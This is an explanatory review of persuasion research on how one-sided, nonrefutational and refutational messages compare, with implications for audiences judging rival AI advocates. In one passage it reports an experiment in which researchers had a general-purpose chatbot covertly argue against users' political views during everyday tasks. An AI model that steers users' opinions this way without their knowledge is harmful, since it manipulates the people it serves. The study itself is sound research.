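# One-sided, two-sided and refutational messages: what persuasion research predicts about audiences hearing rival AI advocates

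## What the research compares, and how its effects are measured

Persuasion research is the experimental study of how messages change what people believe, want or do. One of its oldest questions is how a speaker should treat the other side's arguments. The speaker can leave them out, mention them without answering them, or try to answer them. Since the 1940s, experimenters have written the same case in these forms, given each form to a different group of people and compared how persuasive each form was.

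The question now also applies to AI systems that argue. An AI advocate is an AI system that someone has instructed to argue for one position. Rival AI advocates are two such systems with contrary instructions, arguing before the same audience. Researchers have already tested such rivals before human judges, in a format called AI debate. But most of the older evidence comes from human speakers who spoke unopposed, and it is unclear how much of it carries over to rival AI advocates.

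### Three versions of one leaflet

Suppose a city council is considering cutting the speed limit on residential streets from 30 to 20 miles an hour, and a campaigner for the cut writes a leaflet.

A one-sided message gives only the arguments for its own position. One in favor of a lower speed limit might read, "Drivers stop sooner at 20, and people survive collisions that would kill them at 30. The street gets quieter as well. Support the lower limit."

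A nonrefutational two-sided message mentions opposing arguments and leaves them unanswered. The campaigner keeps the text above and adds: "Opponents point out that bus journeys will take longer and that the police have little time for enforcement."

A refutational two-sided message states the opposing arguments and tries to rebut them: "Opponents point out that bus journeys will take longer. But buses here spend most of the trip at stops and junctions, so the delay is about a minute. Opponents also say the police have little time for enforcement, but cameras can do that job."

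All three leaflets argue for the same position, so "two-sided" does not mean neutral. The refutational leaflet is also the longest and contains the most arguments, so unless experimenters even out the lengths, they are testing the amount of argument as well as its form.

### One speaker or two

If the local taxi drivers also send round a leaflet against the cut, the two leaflets are opposing messages, meaning separate messages from two speakers who argue for contrary positions. They differ from the two-sided leaflet because the campaigner no longer controls which objections appear or how they are worded. The drivers will pick the objection most damaging to the campaigner's case and state it as strongly as they can. If their leaflet comes second, they can also attack what the campaigner wrote about cameras.

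Experiments with one speaker measure which version of the leaflet persuades people more. Experiments with two speakers measure where people end up after reading both sides, which may depend on who came first and how long people waited before deciding. Single-speaker results can therefore mislead when there are two speakers, because the one-sided leaflet might do best with residents who never hear from the drivers and worst with residents who do.

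An audience hearing rival AI advocates is in the two-speaker situation. Each advocate still has to decide what to say about the other's case, and the single-speaker results are relevant to that decision.

### Attitude change and judgment accuracy

Most persuasion experiments measure attitude change, which is movement on a scale of agreement or liking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a typical recent example. People rated a policy on three scales from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and the researchers reported the shift in points. A rating of a policy, such as a speed limit, has no correct value. Judgment accuracy is the share of people who pick the right answer, so it can be measured only where researchers know that answer.

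If 50 out of 100 people already have the right answer to a factual question, an AI advocate for that answer who wins over ten of the others raises accuracy to 60 per cent. An equally persuasive advocate for the wrong answer also changes ten minds, but lowers accuracy to 40 per cent. When rival advocates speak, accuracy may rise over many questions even if listeners on average move no closer to the first speaker than to the second, provided they tend to move towards whichever advocate is right.

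Some evidence suggests that the gap between the two measures is wide in practice. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to fact-check what the persuaders in their experiments wrote. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with attitude change, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. These findings are only correlational, because the researchers did not deliberately vary the accuracy of the claims. The conversations also included no opponent to point out falsehoods, as a rival AI advocate might.

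### Reading an effect size

Researchers often measure the difference in persuasiveness between two forms of a message with the effect size r, a correlation between −1 and 1. A value of 0 means that the two forms work equally well. If half the residents receive one leaflet and half the other, and half of all residents end up backing the lower limit, an r of 0.10 means that 55 per cent of one group back it and 45 per cent of the other.

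The effect size r measures the difference in persuasiveness between two messages and doesn't measure how well either one works. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, warn that readers often misread it. If both leaflets convert a third of the sceptics, r is 0, though both were effective.

O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed 30 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many experiments), each on one choice that a persuader has to make. For the choice between two-sided and one-sided messages, the mean r was −0.002 across 107 studies with 20,111 participants. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the range of plausible values for that mean, runs from −0.035 to 0.030 and is narrow because there are many studies. The 95 per cent prediction interval, which is the range in which the effect in a new, similar study should fall, runs from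 −0.277 to 0.273. In terms of the leaflets, the next experiment could plausibly find the two-sided version ahead by about 64 per cent to 36, or behind by the same margin.

The average is close to zero, but individual results vary widely, partly because this row of figures combines both kinds of two-sided message. Outside advertising, the refutational kind does better on average than a one-sided message. But wide prediction intervals are normal in this field. For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included both positive and negative values, so even the form with the better average will sometimes be less persuasive. The two exceptions were a sales trick that puts a confusing phrase just before the reason to buy, and the amount of evidence. Messages with more evidence did better, with a mean r of 0.225 and a prediction interval from 0.040 to 0.395.

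Experiments that compare a message with no message, or with an irrelevant one, often report results in standard deviations rather than as r. The researcher divides the shift in the average attitude by the spread of attitudes among participants. This figure describes how well a message works, whereas an r from a comparison of two leaflets describes the difference between their effects, so the two should not go on the same scale.

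### Credibility or argument

Researchers often give two explanations for why the treatment of opposing arguments might matter. One is that candour raises the speaker's credibility. A campaigner who admits that buses will slow down has said something against her own interest, and readers may trust the rest of her leaflet more. On this account, mentioning an objection can help even if the speaker doesn't answer it.

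The other explanation is that listeners who can and want to think weigh the arguments for themselves. Its best-known form is the elaboration likelihood model of the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, in which "elaboration" means thinking about the issue. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Petty, 2020) places people on a continuum from little thinking to a great deal. People think more when they are motivated to, for instance because the topic affects them personally or they must answer for their opinion. They also think more when they are better able to, because they have more knowledge or fewer distractions. At the high end, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, people judge the merits of what they read. At the low end, the peripheral route, they use shortcuts, such as whether they like the speaker or how many arguments there seem to be. O'Keefe, in *Argumentation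 studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, describes the two routes as idealized extremes and expects a mixture of both at intermediate levels of thinking. Shortcuts have less influence as thinking increases, but they can still have some.

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken, who developed a closely related model, ran one of the early tests. In the first experiment in her *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), undergraduates read an interview with a university administrator who praised or insulted students, then gave two or six arguments for a proposal such as a move to trimesters. Some students expected to discuss that topic at a later session, and others expected to discuss a different one. Those who expected to discuss it were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's likability made no difference. The other students were influenced by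 the administrator's likability but not by the number of arguments. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, reports a similar pattern with magazine advertisements. The quality of the arguments mattered more to readers with high involvement in the product, while the endorser, a sports celebrity or an ordinary citizen, mattered more to readers with low involvement.

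The effect of the number of arguments is hard to interpret, because a long list can evidently persuade careful listeners by its content and careless listeners by its length. In an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, students read three strong arguments for higher tuition fees, three weak ones, or all six. When the fees were to rise at their own university, they judged the arguments on their merits. When it was a distant university, they went by the number of arguments, and six persuaded them more than three. In an earlier experiment by Chaiken, the involved students were the ones who responded to the number.

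The two explanations make different predictions about the leaflets. If candour persuades readers, mentioning the bus delay should help even without an answer, and readers should rate the campaigner as more honest. If readers weigh arguments, an unanswered objection gives them one more reason to vote against, while a good answer removes it, and both effects should be largest among residents who care about the street. Both explanations can be right, since credibility is one of the shortcuts that the elaboration likelihood model allows for. An AI advocate probably gains less from appearing candid, at least when the audience knows that someone instructed the system to argue that side.

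The model has a weakness that matters for judgment accuracy. O'Keefe points out that researchers in this tradition used pretests to choose their "strong" arguments, counting an argument as strong if people who thought carefully about it had mostly favourable thoughts. He thinks these arguments were probably also better by independent standards, but the experiments cannot establish that, so evidence that attentive listeners follow strong arguments does not yet show that they follow sound ones.

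### An AI advocate with no opponent

The baseline for any prediction about two AI advocates is how much one can persuade people alone. Hackenburg and colleagues measured this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people receiving the messages. In the first three, each conversation was about one of ten UK policy positions, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

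The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm moved people 5.9 points less than the AI did. In the last experiment, participants could donate real money from a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser.

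The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they say. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Thirteen averages is a small sample, but the result agrees with the older finding on amount of evidence.

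Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that suits a given listener, or people may take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. The difference could be large for rival AI advocates, because a listener who judges only by length has no basis for choosing between two equally long cases, while one who weighs the content has two sets of reasons to compare.

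Most of the effect did not last. In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, even though people had formed their opinions under a rapid stream of claims. The elaboration likelihood model holds that opinions last longer when people have thought about them, so one might have expected these opinions to fade faster.

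Participants had also agreed to have these conversations, for pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. For one group, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Another group used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage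 points, respectively.

Part of the gap arises because four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features to the site to bring it up more often. But the estimated effect on those who encountered it because of the hidden instruction was only 0.068. The covert mentions were also brief. The sentences that named the policy totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition. Timing may matter too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. An audience that has come to hear rival AI advocates is much closer to the open condition, so 0.36 is the more relevant figure, but a major limitation is that nobody in that condition heard the other side.

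Participants in the open condition rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than people in a placebo conversation did, but it still persuaded them.

Velez and colleagues also noticed that, in its covert messages, the chatbot often acknowledged basic income's benefits before arguing against it, but often left out the drawbacks when arguing for it. The covert effect was larger among opponents of the policy, who heard the case for it, than among supporters (0.057 compared with 0.022). This difference can't be attributed to the one-sided form, because the chatbot also argued for the policy more often, in about 3.0 conversations per person compared with 1.8 against it. To isolate the effect of form, an experimenter has to keep the position fixed and change only what the speaker says about the opposing side.

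## The US Army's one-sided and two-sided broadcasts of 1945

One of the first experiments to compare a one-sided message with a two-sided one took place at an American army camp in April 1945. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, psychologists who had worked in the War Department's Research Branch, described it in a chapter of their 1949 book *Experiments on Mass Communication*. Schramm (1954) reprinted the chapter in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*.

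The people who produced the Army's orientation programmes, which explained the war to soldiers, often disagreed about whether to include opposing arguments when most of the evidence favoured one conclusion. Some wanted to leave them out because mentioning them might only raise doubts. Others thought soldiers had a right to all the relevant material, and expected that men who already disagreed with the conclusion would spend the programme going over their own arguments and resent the speaker for leaving them out.

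Some soldiers had already noticed one-sidedness in the Army's films. Lowery and De Fleur report in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* that, in one study, about a third of the men who watched *The Battle of Britain* called it essentially true but one-sided at times. According to a reader's notes on *Experiments on Mass Communication* (2026), the minority who criticised the films as propaganda were better educated than the rest.

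Early in 1945 the Army received reports that hopes of a quick victory were hurting morale, and it ordered that troops be told how much fighting remained. This gave the researchers a suitable topic because there were real arguments on both sides, though most military experts expected a long war against Japan.

### The two programmes

The Armed Forces Radio Service recorded two versions of a commentator's analysis of the Pacific war. In both, the commentator concluded that the war would be hard and would last at least two years after victory in Europe.

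The one-sided programme ran for about 15 minutes. It covered the distances and supply problems in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the large part of the Japanese army that American troops had not yet met, and the determination of the Japanese people. The two-sided programme contained all of this in the same form, plus about four minutes on American advantages and Japanese weaknesses. The commentator mentioned the US Navy's victories, the progress made while fighting on two fronts, the forces that victory in Europe would free, Japan's shipping losses and weaker industry, and the damage that air attacks would still do. He raised each point where it was relevant. The extra minutes therefore added no arguments for the programme's conclusion that the war would be long.

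Accounts differ on whether the commentator refuted the opposing points. Lowery and De Fleur write that he presented them early and then carefully rebutted them. But Hovland and colleagues write that the programme "mentioned" them throughout, and they describe no answers to particular points. The commentator argued that the war would be long despite America's advantages. He didn't deny that the US Navy was superior, for example, but gave more weight to the difficulties. That makes the programme closer to a nonrefutational two-sided message than to a refutational one, though telling an audience that the objections are outweighed is a kind of reply.

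The book's advice on refutation fits this reading. According to the reader's notes, Hovland and colleagues recommended refuting an opposing argument only with an obviously compelling and strictly factual answer, because a weaker one would needlessly antagonise those who disagreed. They advised speakers to raise early any points they could not refute, because these would do less damage to the conclusion there, and to leave refutations until late, after other arguments had softened the opposition.

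### How the experiment worked

In the first week of April, men in eight training companies filled in what looked like a general War Department survey. The researchers hid their questions about Japan among unrelated ones. The following week, eight platoons, one picked at random from each company, heard the one-sided programme at their weekly orientation meeting. Eight others heard the two-sided programme, and a further eight, the control group, heard neither.

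The men then filled in a second questionnaire, supposedly to tell the producers what they thought of the programme. Both questionnaires asked for their best guess at how long the war would last after V-E Day. The answers were anonymous, so the researchers matched each man's two forms by details such as his date of birth and years of schooling. Many men missed one of the two sessions, which left 214 men for each programme and 197 controls.

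Lowery and De Fleur date the second questionnaire to a week after the broadcasts, but Hovland and colleagues state that the men filled it in immediately afterwards. The results therefore don't show how long any effect lasted.

### Equal effects overall, unequal effects within the audience

Both programmes changed many minds, by almost the same amount. Lowery and De Fleur reproduce the book's figures for the share of men who expected the war to last more than a year and a half. That share rose from 37 to 59 per cent among men who heard the one-sided programme and from 38 to 59 per cent among men who heard the two-sided one. It fell from 36 to 34 per cent in the control group.

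Both programmes made their audiences worse at predicting the length of the war, and presenting both sides did not prevent this. Japan surrendered in August 1945, about three months after V-E Day. The commentator had given the view of most military experts, and almost nobody in the War Department knew about the atomic bomb.

Hovland and colleagues then split the audience by initial opinion. They classed men who had first guessed less than two years as against the commentator's position, and the rest as in favour of it. To calculate the net effect for each group, they took the percentage of men whose estimate grew by at least half a year, subtracted the percentage whose estimate shrank by at least that much, and then subtracted the same figure for comparable men in the control group. They also did this for men who had and had not graduated from high school, and for each combination of education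 and initial opinion.

| Group | One-sided programme, net effect | Two-sided programme, net effect | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All opponents | 36% | 48% | +12 |
| All supporters | 52% | 23% | −29 |
| All non-graduates | 46% | 31% | −15 |
| All graduates | 35% | 49% | +14 |
| Non-graduate opponents | 44% | 51% | +7 |
| Non-graduate supporters | 64% | −3% | −67 |
| Graduate opponents | 30% | 44% | +14 |
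| Graduate supporters | 39% | 54% | +15 |

The experiment became famous for the result in the first two rows. The two-sided programme did better than the one-sided programme with opponents, but worse with supporters. Opponents outnumbered supporters by roughly three to one, so the two-sided programme's modest advantage among opponents cancelled out its big disadvantage among supporters.

But in the last four rows, the two-sided programme did better in three of the four groups, including supporters who had finished high school. The one-sided programme's advantages among supporters and among non-graduates both came entirely from supporters who had not graduated. Hovland and colleagues suggest that these men may not have known or considered the American advantages until the commentator listed them.

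### The missing argument about Russia

The men rated the two-sided programme slightly lower than the one-sided one, although Hovland and colleagues had expected them to find it more complete. Of those who heard the one-sided programme, 61 per cent said it did a good job of giving the facts and 48 per cent said it took all the important facts into account. For the two-sided programme, the figures were 54 and 42 per cent.

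The researchers traced this to the prospect of Soviet help against Japan, which neither programme mentioned. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, and the programmes could not take a position on how much help to expect from it. But less than a week before the broadcasts, the Soviet government had announced that it would not renew its non-aggression pact with Japan. About 41 per cent of the soldiers were counting on a great deal of Russian help. When asked on the questionnaire which important topics were missing, 23 per cent of those who had heard the two-sided programme wrote in Russian aid, compared with 13 per cent of those who had heard the one-sided programme.

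The omission apparently did the most harm among men who expected a short war partly because of Russia. Only 37 per cent of them thought the two-sided programme did a good job of giving the facts, compared with 53 per cent for the one-sided programme. Among men who expected a short war without much Russian help, the figures were 61 per cent for the two-sided programme and 56 per cent for the one-sided.

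Hovland and colleagues concluded that a speaker who tries to cover both sides must include every important opposing argument the audience knows. Listeners don't hold omissions against an openly one-sided case. But once a speaker raises some objections, listeners expect the rest, and a speaker who leaves out an important one may look less fair than one who raised none.

The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the ratings, but an earlier test gave it some support. They had tried both programmes on 347 infantry reinforcements in March, when Russian help was less prominent in the news. Those men noticed the omission about equally often in both versions, and they did rate the two-sided programme as more complete.

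There is weaker evidence that the omission also made the programme less persuasive. Among opponents who counted on Russia, the two-sided programme's net effect was 7 points larger than the one-sided programme's (43 against 36 per cent). Among other opponents, it was 16 points larger (52 against 36). With about 70 to 85 men in each group, the 9-point difference between these advantages could easily be due to chance.

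These figures are also hard to reconcile with the idea that two-sided messages work by making the speaker seem more honest. The men who counted on Russia thought less of the two-sided programme's coverage, yet it persuaded them at least as well as the one-sided programme did. Perhaps hearing some of their own reasons acknowledged kept them from silently arguing back, as some of the Army's producers had predicted.

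An AI advocate whose audience knows which side it has to argue is much like the one-sided commentator, and listeners probably won't expect it to cover everything. An advocate that promises to consider both sides takes a bigger risk if it leaves something out. The soldiers had to notice for themselves that Russia was missing, whereas a rival AI advocate has good reason to point out such a gap.

### From one experiment to a textbook rule

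Students of communication still learn the advice that came out of the experiment, which is to give supporters one side of an argument and opponents both sides. *Mass media effects*, a set of university lecture notes, presents the finding in almost those terms.

Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, reports the results by education, including the two-sided programme's advantage with better-educated men, whatever their initial opinion. He then passes on a summary by Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley, which leaves out education. According to their summary, a two-sided message works better if the audience disagrees at first or will later hear the other side, and worse if the audience agrees and will hear nothing more. The condition about hearing the other side came from a follow-up by Lumsdaine and Janis, in which some listeners heard a hostile reply a week later. By this rule, an AI advocate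 with a rival should always use a two-sided message, even with an audience of supporters.

The Social Science Research Council, which had sponsored the book, gave an earlier and more careful summary when it announced the book in June 1949. It reported that the two-sided version worked better for men of greater intellectual ability regardless of their initial position, which contradicts the rule's advice about supporters.

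The advice about opponents is based on a larger sample, about 150 opponents for each programme. If we treat the net effects as simple percentages, the 12-point difference has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 23 points. The real uncertainty is greater, because the net figures combine changes in both directions and because the researchers assigned whole platoons, whose members heard the programme together and could influence one another. So the two-sided programme probably did work better on opponents, but the evidence isn't strong.

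The advice about supporters depends on far fewer men. Subtracting the opponents leaves at most 62 supporters who heard the one-sided programme and 64 who heard the two-sided one. About half of them had not finished high school, so the 67-point difference comes from some 30 to 35 men per programme. Hovland and colleagues warn that such small groups give unstable results, though they put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at less than one in 100. Some real difference among these men therefore seems likely, but its size is very uncertain. The reversal among supporters who had finished high school also comes from about 30 men per programme, so its 15-point advantage is compatible with no difference.

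The two-sided programme seems to have had no effect on the less educated supporters. The net effect was −3 per cent, which in a group of this size is about one man. Lowery and De Fleur therefore go too far when they write that the programme confused these supporters and pushed their opinions the wrong way.

The measure of success was also a problem. The commentator argued for at least two years, and supporters were men who had already guessed two years or more. If a supporter guessed two and a half years both before and after the programme, he agreed with the commentator both times, but the researchers recorded no effect. The experiment therefore measured whether a programme pushed supporters further, so campaigners who only want to keep the support they already have can't learn much from it.

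The study used one topic and one pair of recordings. The opposing arguments were good news about the soldiers' own side, and many of the men must have known them already. Cohen reports later work by Thistlethwaite and Kamenetzky (1955) in which a message was less persuasive if it mentioned unfamiliar opposing facts or left out well-known ones. The 1945 results may therefore have depended on how much each man already knew, which his education and initial opinion roughly indicated. This would change the advice for rival AI advocates, since an opponent will raise unfamiliar objections anyway and a speaker gains little by omitting them.

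Hovland and colleagues recognised the general difficulty elsewhere in their book. According to the Council's announcement, researchers who want to find out whether films or radio teach better need a sizable sample of films and radio programmes, for the same reason that they need a sample of people. Researchers comparing one-sided and two-sided messages likewise need a sizable sample of each. O'Keefe and Hoeken, who had many such experiments to draw on, concluded that persuaders can't count on choices like this one even when someone specifies the conditions under which each form should work.

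## O'Keefe's review of 107 experiments on one-sided and two-sided messages

After the Army study, other researchers ran dozens of similar experiments, with conflicting results. Sometimes the two-sided message was more persuasive, sometimes the one-sided message was, and often the two differed little in persuasiveness. Many researchers tried to explain the conflict by differences in the audience, much as the 1945 rule explains results by whether listeners are supporters or opponents. The communication researcher Mike Allen found a simpler explanation in the messages.

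### Two kinds of message under one name

Suppose one researcher tests the speed-limit leaflet that mentions slower buses without answering the objection, and another tests the leaflet that also explains why the delay is only a minute. Both will report a result for "two-sided messages". If answering the objection helps and mentioning it without an answer hurts, their results will conflict even when their audiences are identical, and the average of the two will be close to zero.

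In a 1987 meta-analysis, Allen and Sally Jackson sorted the existing experiments by whether the two-sided messages refuted the opposing arguments, and Allen published a similar meta-analysis in 1991. Two-sided messages that refuted opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages, which were more persuasive than two-sided messages that did not refute them.

The earlier experiments in which the speaker answered objections may also have differed from the rest in topic, length or audience, and any of these could have produced the ranking. Allen and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, therefore compared the three forms in new experiments using 17 messages. They found the same ranking, and the effects were consistent across the messages.

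Most experimenters in this field write only one message of each form. With 17, one unusually good rebuttal is much less likely to explain the ranking.

But the consistency may not extend far beyond those messages. Researchers who prepare all their materials for one project probably hold the rebuttals to a similar standard. Dividing participants among 17 messages also leaves few readers for each, so the researchers could easily miss real differences between messages.

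### The figures in O'Keefe's review

O'Keefe published a cautionary note on Allen's meta-analysis in 1993 and his own review of 107 experiments, with 20,111 participants, in 1999. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) summarises the main results. Refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages across 42 experiments (average r = 0.08), while nonrefutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided messages across 65 experiments (average r = −0.05).

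The separate averages suggest that mentioning opposing arguments makes a message more persuasive if the speaker refutes them and less persuasive if the speaker doesn't. These effects nearly cancel out when the experiments are combined, so the overall average alone would suggest that mentioning the other side makes no difference. If each experiment counts equally, 42 results averaging 0.08 and 65 averaging −0.05 have a combined average of 0.001, which is practically the same as the −0.002 that O'Keefe and Hoeken later calculated for all 107.

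The difference of 0.13 between the two averages is not a reliable estimate of the effect of answering an objection, because the 42 experiments and the 65 had different topics and audiences, and they included advertisements, in which an unanswered drawback seems to do less harm. The experiments by Allen and colleagues are better evidence on this point because they compared the three forms directly.

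O'Keefe's review gave the 1945 rule little support. Neither the audience's initial opinion nor its education appears to have consistently affected whether one-sided or two-sided messages were more persuasive. On this evidence, an advocate speaking to supporters has no good reason to leave out objections it can answer.

In 2002, O'Keefe examined whether arguing well makes persuaders less persuasive. He took his standards mainly from pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument in which anyone who advances a position must be willing to defend it against objections. Refuting an objection meets that duty, and ignoring it doesn't. He found that meeting this duty didn't conflict with persuading people, and neither did meeting several other standards. Messages were more persuasive when they stated their conclusion explicitly (an r of about 0.10), named their sources (0.07) or spelled out their supporting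 arguments more completely (0.14). Refuting objections increases persuasion by about as much.

The experiments compared messages that attempted a refutation with messages that didn't, without requiring that the refutation be correct. If a campaigner invents the claim that buses spend most of the trip at stops, her leaflet still counts as refutational, and readers who don't know the local buses may find it just as convincing as a true one. The 0.08 therefore measures attitude change and gives no reason to expect that audiences will judge more accurately.

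### What an r of 0.08 means in people

An r of 0.08 means that if 100 residents read the refutational leaflet and 100 others read the one-sided leaflet, about 54 of the first group and 46 of the second would back the lower speed limit. These figures are 50 per cent plus and minus half of 0.08, or four percentage points.

The difference of eight supporters per hundred readers is a net figure, so more than eight may have reacted differently to the two leaflets. Some readers may back the limit only if they see the rebuttals, and a smaller number may back it only if they don't, because the leaflet with the rebuttals introduces an objection they had never thought of.

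This conversion assumes that about half of all readers end up on the speaker's side. When support is rarer, the same r means a smaller difference in the number of supporters. If only one reader in ten ends up in favour, an r of 0.08 corresponds to about 12 supporters per hundred compared with 8. On a scale of agreement, an r of 0.08 is a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. O'Keefe and Hoeken compare an r of 0.10 to a difference of three IQ points, so 0.08 would be a little under two and a half.

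An effect of this size is very hard to detect in a single experiment. O'Keefe and Hoeken note that a researcher needs 780 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an r of 0.10. For 0.08, the same calculation gives about 1,200. The experiments in O'Keefe's review averaged 188 participants. If the true effect were always 0.08, about one in five experiments of that size would produce a statistically significant difference. For the nonrefutational effect of −0.05, about one in ten would.

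This is a second reason the early literature looked so confused. Even if every researcher had kept the two kinds of message apart, most would have reported no difference, and the few who reported one would usually have been lucky to find it. O'Keefe and Hoeken also warn that if researchers were less likely to publish small or null differences, the averages in reviews like this one are too high.

Small effects can still matter. Eight voters in a hundred would decide most close elections, though a real campaign could not count on nearly that many, because voters hear much more than one leaflet. An AI advocate could also combine refutation with other features that help on average, such as more evidence and an explicit conclusion. O'Keefe and Hoeken know of no direct evidence that such gains add up. In related research on programmes to change people's behaviour, combinations have sometimes done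 better than single measures, sometimes worse and sometimes about the same.

### How often refutation should lose

O'Keefe and Hoeken's 2021 analysis used the same 107 experiments, so it is not new evidence about whether refutation works. It added the prediction interval, which runs from −0.277 to 0.273 for all two-sided messages combined.

That interval covers both kinds of message, but it allows a rough estimate for refutational messages alone. Its width implies that the effects have a standard deviation of about 0.14. A little of this variation comes from the gap between the refutational and nonrefutational averages, and removing it leaves a standard deviation of about 0.12 within each kind, assuming that both kinds vary equally. Refutational messages have an average effect of 0.08, so their prediction interval is roughly −0.17 to 0.33.

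In the leaflet example, the next campaigner who adds rebuttals could plausibly end up ahead by 66 to 34 or behind by 58 to 42. If the effects follow a bell curve, a refutational message should be less persuasive than a one-sided message about one time in four. On the same assumption, a nonrefutational message should beat a one-sided one about one time in three.

| Kind of two-sided message | Experiments | Average r against one-sided | Supporters per hundred, two-sided against one-sided | Estimated share of cases in which the two-sided message does worse |
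|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refutational | 42 | 0.08 | 54 against 46 | about 1 in 4 |
| Nonrefutational | 65 | −0.05 | 47 or 48 against 52 or 53 | about 2 in 3 |

The last column depends on its assumptions. Refutations may vary more than bare mentions do, since a writer can answer an objection well or badly, and in that case refutation loses more often than one time in four. The column also describes true effects. In an experiment with about 190 participants, chance would push the share of disappointing results for refutation closer to three in ten.

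More detailed rules about when to mention the other side have not made the outcome much more predictable. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at 52 cases in which one form had a statistically significant average advantage under a stated condition, such as a particular kind of audience or message. In 49 of them, the interval for the effect still ran from negative to positive. They also looked at 214 combinations of two conditions across all the message choices they studied, including 28 for one-sided and two-sided messages. Only three of the 214 had an interval entirely on one side of zero, so at least 25 of the 28 did not.

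One possible reason is that these analyses examine conditions that a reviewer can easily identify from a research report, like the medium or the type of participant. O'Keefe and Hoeken call these conditions surface-level and allow that subtler ones may matter more. For refutation, the quality of the rebuttal is an obvious candidate. Hovland and colleagues advised speakers in 1949 to refute only with a compelling, factual answer. A reviewer who reads that a message "refuted two opposing arguments" can't tell whether it followed that advice.

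The odds favor refuting the other side's points, so this is the sensible policy for someone who has to choose, though they should expect a small gain and some failures. Knowing that an advocate refuted those points helps very little in predicting the outcome of one particular exchange.

### The same comparison with an AI label

In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the refutation advantage holds when readers think the message comes from an AI system. They recruited 543 adults through a Chinese research platform. Each participant read a false claim that doctors do not recommend flu vaccination for pregnant women because of risks to mother and fetus, and then read a correction. The one-sided correction gave only evidence that the vaccine is safe. The refutational correction acknowledged common worries and then answered them.

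The researchers labelled the correction as coming from the chatbot DeepSeek, from China's National Health Commission, or from an unspecified online source. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believed that pregnant women can safely have the vaccine.

| Label on the correction | One-sided correction | Refutational correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 5.09 | 5.56 | 0.47 |
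| Health authority | 5.66 | 5.81 | 0.15 |
| Unspecified | 5.26 | 5.59 | 0.33 |

Overall, the refutational correction scored 5.65 and the one-sided correction 5.34. That difference corresponds to an r of about 0.13, or 56 people per hundred against 44, which is a little above O'Keefe's average and well inside the estimated interval. Xu and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the label changed the advantage of refutation. The advantage looks largest under the chatbot label, as one would expect if a source with little authority had more to gain from a careful argument, but with about 90 people in each cell, the differences between labels could easily be due to chance.

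The label mattered at least as much as the correction's form. Readers believed the correction more, by 0.41 points on average, when it carried the health authority's name instead of the chatbot's. A one-sided correction from the authority scored slightly higher than a refutational one from the chatbot.

The experiment covered only one topic. The researchers did not ask what participants believed beforehand or include a group that saw no correction, so the experiment can compare the corrections with each other but can't show that any of them changed anyone's mind. It is closer to a two-speaker situation than most of O'Keefe's 107 experiments because the readers had just seen a contrary claim, but that claim was a single sentence and nobody replied to the correction.

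### Why refutation might help

O'Keefe's explanation is that a speaker who raises an objection without answering it gives the audience a reason to disagree, while a speaker who answers it removes one. This one idea explains the whole ranking. It also predicts that refutation will help most with listeners who already have the objection in mind. Opponents presumably have more objections in mind than supporters do, so the lack of a dependable difference in how much refutation helps each group counts somewhat against the explanation. This evidence is weak, though, because two people may oppose a speed limit for unrelated reasons, and a leaflet that answers an objection about buses addresses only one of them.

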